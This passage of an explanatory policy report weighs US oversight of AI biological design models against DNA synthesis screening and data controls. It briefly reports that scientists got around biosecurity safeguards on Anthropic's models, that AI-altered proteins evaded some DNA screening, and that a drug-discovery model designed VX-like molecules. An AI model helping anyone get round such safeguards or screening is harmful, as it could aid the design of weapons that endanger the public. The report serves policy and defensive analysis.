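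The ban's scope depends on what it means for research to "involve" such an entity. The policy's definition depends largely on where the research takes place. It does not cover a scientist from a country of concern who works in an American laboratory. Read literally, it also does not cover an American team that downloads a model published in such a country, since the team does its own research in the United States. The case is harder when a partner supplies unpublished data or runs part of the training on its own computers.

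### Has any guidance appeared?

OSTP gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Lists of entities of concern were due the same day, although officials need only publish them "as appropriate". Elsewhere in the policy, OSTP gave departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their implementation guidance, so an agency that missed the November deadline could cite the later one.

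There is no sign that NIH met the earlier deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, contained no NIH guidance on carrying out the 2026 policy in a copy stored on 24 November, which included NIH notices up to 16 November. The policy was still on its watchlist, with advice to keep monitoring agency guidance. NIH was much faster with the DNA screening rules, publishing guidance on 13 November, eight days after the White House issued them. For now, computational researchers seem to have only the short passage in the policy itself to guide them.

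They may also be unsure whether their institution needs a review committee. CITI Program notes that the policy describes this duty in two ways. One passage requires an IRE only at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, while another requires every institution with any federal life sciences funding to set one up within 180 days. An institute that does only computational biology could therefore need no committee, or it could have to find five members with life science expertise. OSTP did not ask for any members with expertise in computing.

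## What commentators said was left uncovered, and the replies

Commentators found four gaps in how the 2024 policy treated computational work, and the 2026 policy left them largely open. Many of the comments come from the National Academies workshop of April 2025, where speakers gave their own views, not the Academies' conclusions. They were discussing how to share computational research safely, so few of them set out to criticise the policy.

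The most obvious gap was that institutions could choose whether to review in silico models. The Congressional Research Service wrote in August 2024 that the policy "does not cover, or have oversight of" them. The National Academies wrote that such policies focus on physical laboratory work and do little to help evaluate what computational studies produce. According to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), Jim Brase said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research but lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently what to release.

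Developers without federal money had no obligations under the policy. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, told the workshop, "I own my own company, so I am the oversight." The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. That figure covers work on pathogens, so it probably misses companies that only build models.

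Compiling a dataset did not trigger review either. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider applying existing oversight rules to the data used to train AI models. At the workshop, most participants worried about aggregation, in which many harmless-looking datasets and models combine to create a dangerous capability. A committee that assesses one project at a time could approve every component of such a capability.

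Nobody had to check code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) before a developer released them. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that developers can post both at any stage and on almost any platform. Many developers do not care about journal publication and have "completely sidestepped this entire process", he said in the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025).

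### The case for mandatory review

These gaps do not by themselves show that the government should have required review. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Some models materially help people design dangerous agents.
2. Releasing a model or dataset can itself do harm.
3. Later checks would not reliably stop someone who misused it.
4. Institutional committees could do the review at a tolerable cost.

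#### Do models help people design dangerous agents?

Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology co-chaired the 2025 National Academies study *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which found that AI tools helped more with ideas and design than with building and testing. In the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), she describes AI-generated designs as hypotheses on a computer and says they become a worry only when someone transfers them into the physical world.

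Stuart also argued that the tools cannot make a highly transmissible virus because the data for such a complex task do not exist. She said they are powerful at designing molecules because that task is relatively simple and data are abundant. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the harm a virus does depends partly on how its host responds, which is often unknown for a new virus.

A Stanford team has since used its Evo genome models to design several hundred candidate genomes based on ΦX174, a well-studied virus that infects bacteria, and 16 produced functional viruses, according to 张 (2026), in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*. Some performed about as well as their natural counterparts, and some overcame the resistance of two bacterial strains to ΦX174. A review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), notes that the 16 differed substantially from known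 sequences. It also reports that the AI model Claude autonomously designed new binding proteins, which experiments then validated.

Most of the candidate genomes failed, but that is not very reassuring. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center told the workshop that a design tool does not have to be fully accurate to be effective. Stuart agreed and said that good filtering matters more than good design because it leaves a laboratory fewer candidates to test.

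Still, the Stanford result falls far short of designing a human pathogen, since ΦX174 is small and does not infect people. *From prompts to genomes* cautions that a plausible sequence may not be a feasible genome, because a virus must also package its genetic material and function in a particular host. As of September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen from end to end and validated it in the laboratory.

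The lack of such a study is weak evidence of safety, because responsible scientists would not attempt one. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, described the same difficulty with proteins, saying that reviewers cannot make a suspicious protein to see whether it would be an effective weapon.

The premise is therefore well supported for simple viruses and individual proteins, but it is still a forecast for traits such as transmissibility between people. The evidence could justify reviewing a small number of models, though it gives little reason to review computational biology in general.

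#### Can a release do harm by itself?

Supporters of review can point out that a developer can reconsider a decision to withhold something at any time, but nobody can undo sharing it openly. One workshop participant described this as a "fundamental asymmetry."

For a conference presentation, Ekins and his colleagues used their company's drug discovery model to design molecules with properties similar to known toxins, including the nerve agent VX. They later described the exercise in an article, which went online by mistake and remained freely available for a month. People who wanted to use the technology to design chemical weapons then contacted Ekins, and he refused to help. The case involved chemistry, not biology, and Ekins did not report that anyone was harmed. But it shows that a publication can attract people with bad intentions, and that a developer with no training in dual-use issues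 may not expect this.

Gronvall replied that it is nearly impossible to foresee how a design will perform in the laboratory or how a malicious person might misuse it. She also argued that withholding knowledge can cause harm. In her view, scientists know too little about the H5N1 influenza virus now circulating in birds and cows, partly because it has been so hard to study, and people could die as a result if it caused a pandemic. She added that restrictions in the United States would not prevent the same work elsewhere.

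Her point about prediction raises a serious problem for any committee that has to approve or reject a release, but it does not show that release is safe. If nobody can tell in advance which models people will misuse, there is some reason to be careful with those that could do the most damage.

EvolutionaryScale, an AI company, removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM-3. The company's Nick Sofroniew said this largely preserved the model's usefulness but made it worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness. Much of that loss affects scientists who work on vaccines and other treatments. Stuart doubted that such measures would stop a determined adversary, who could retrain the model on other data.

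#### Would later checks catch a misuser?

Turning a digital design into a physical agent usually requires synthetic DNA or RNA, so the government may not need to review the models if suppliers screen their orders. The White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, issued on 5 November 2026, is the main federal attempt to make that screening reliable. The 2024 framework it replaced relied mostly on suppliers to attest to their own screening, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

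Under the new policy:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy benchtop synthesis machines, as well as DNA and RNA, from certified suppliers, which the federal health department will list publicly.
- Suppliers must verify their customers' identity and legitimacy, and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
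- Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with an exception for limited offline use.

The requirements take effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an institution that violates them can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

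The policy regulates purchases, so its duties fall on suppliers and customers. When an order comes in, the supplier can identify the customer and examine the sequence, whichever model produced it. A developer that only releases software takes no part in the sale, but a federally funded developer that orders DNA to test its own designs is also a customer.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but were not satisfied with it. Drawing on coverage in *Science*, 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but objected to its vague wording and its exemption for sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gronvall noted that scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules for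 benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

Two other weaknesses matter more for the argument about models. Like the 2024 policy, this policy binds only recipients of federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative pointed out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It urged Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

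Screening also depends heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, but design tools can produce sequences that look unfamiliar. In a pilot project, Microsoft and an industry consortium confirmed that AI tools could alter proteins enough to get past some screening systems. Twist Bioscience then worked with Microsoft on ways to find and reduce such risks. NIST is due to set new standards and test screeners against them, but Endy was unsure whether the agency would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

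Safeguards on AI models that users reach through a company's servers are another possible check, but they can also fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had circumvented biosecurity safeguards on its models. The company did not assert that they intended harm. Such safeguards are harder to maintain once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can run and alter their own copies.

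Later checks are therefore incomplete, as the case for mandatory review assumes. But a supplier can stop a dangerous order even if the model behind it came from a private company or another country and no American university committee could have reviewed that model.

#### Could committees do the review at a tolerable cost?

The 2024 policy did not require institutional review entities to have computing expertise. Its review process suited laboratory work, which usually has a fixed location and takes time. Workshop participants warned that in silico research often moves faster than conventional review. A developer could post a model online weeks before a committee finished reviewing it.

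Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* told the workshop that 98 per cent of published studies in the field share their code. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, one of the NSABB's original members, thought that the publication stage was "way too late" to stop something dangerous. That favours review at the start of a project, which is where the 2024 policy put it for laboratory work. But Imperiale said that most people who do this kind of review do not know what the concerns are.

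Besides the complaints about ambiguous language and missing NIH instructions, the Congressional Research Service reported a broader complaint that the number of overlapping biosafety policies already made it harder for institutions to do research. Others argued that further requirements would raise costs and inhibit innovation, and might push research overseas. The Research Service suggested that Congress ask institutions whether they had the resources and training to carry out the 2024 policy.

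Money would not resolve disagreements among reviewers. When Twist Bioscience and Microsoft sought advice on publishing their screening results, Diggans found that reviewers' opinions varied with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence because the process continued until everyone was satisfied. Committees at different universities could easily reach opposite decisions about the same model.

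EvolutionaryScale tested its models internally on a defined set of risky tasks, then asked outside experts to assess the models against structured criteria. Sofroniew said the experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. This shows that at least one well-resourced developer can have a model reviewed. But the company wrote the criteria and recruited the experts itself, so the review was less independent than a mandatory one would need to be.

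Some participants suggested limiting the burden by having researchers answer a few screening questions, such as whether a model could increase a pathogen's virulence. Only a "yes" would lead to a full review. Most projects would then pass quickly, and the burden might be tolerable if institutions could call on computing experts for the few difficult cases. A requirement to review every biological model in depth would be much harder to defend.

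### Two alternatives

#### If a model can do this, then review it

The National Academies' 2025 study discussed an "if-then" approach, in which people agree in advance that a particular capability will trigger a particular response. In one workshop participant's example, a model that enables the design of a novel pathogen with high fidelity would trigger expert review before publication. Stuart suggested considering what a design is meant to do and how easily and accurately a laboratory could make it.

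The 2024 guidance gives the example of tools "designed to" make dangerous predictions. A test of demonstrated capability would also cover a general-purpose model whose developers had no interest in pathogens. It would not affect most developers until their models passed the threshold.

Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University proposed a method for writing the thresholds. She would first define the outcomes to prevent and the people who might cause them, then work backwards to the points where information or capabilities become dangerous.

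Testing is difficult because making a dangerous design to prove that a model works would create the risk the test is meant to detect. EvolutionaryScale uses harmless proxy tasks instead. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run risky experiments under strict controls.

Some capabilities also appear only after release. One participant cited AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Other scientists later adapted it to design new proteins. An if-then rule that applied only before publication would not cover such a development.

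#### Control the data

In February 2026 researchers proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which would put controls on biological data instead of on models. The name resembles that of the four biosafety levels, which laboratories use to match their precautions to the danger of their work.

The idea fits Stuart's argument that a lack of data keeps models from designing complex traits. If he is right, controlling a small amount of sensitive data could limit the most dangerous capabilities while leaving model developers free to publish. The Stanford team behind the AI-designed viruses made the related suggestion that developers exclude sensitive viral sequences from training data. Data controls would also address the gap left when OSTP dropped its 2023 idea of having certain datasets trigger review.

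Restricting data has weaknesses similar to those of withholding a model. Controls cannot recall data that are already public, and a restricted dataset is less useful to people developing vaccines. Brase doubted that tiered access would work well in practice, because a developer loses control of a product as soon as anyone outside has it.

Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, thought a tiered system would be relatively easy to build. She found it harder to say who should be responsible for it, and warned against leaving the job to researchers.
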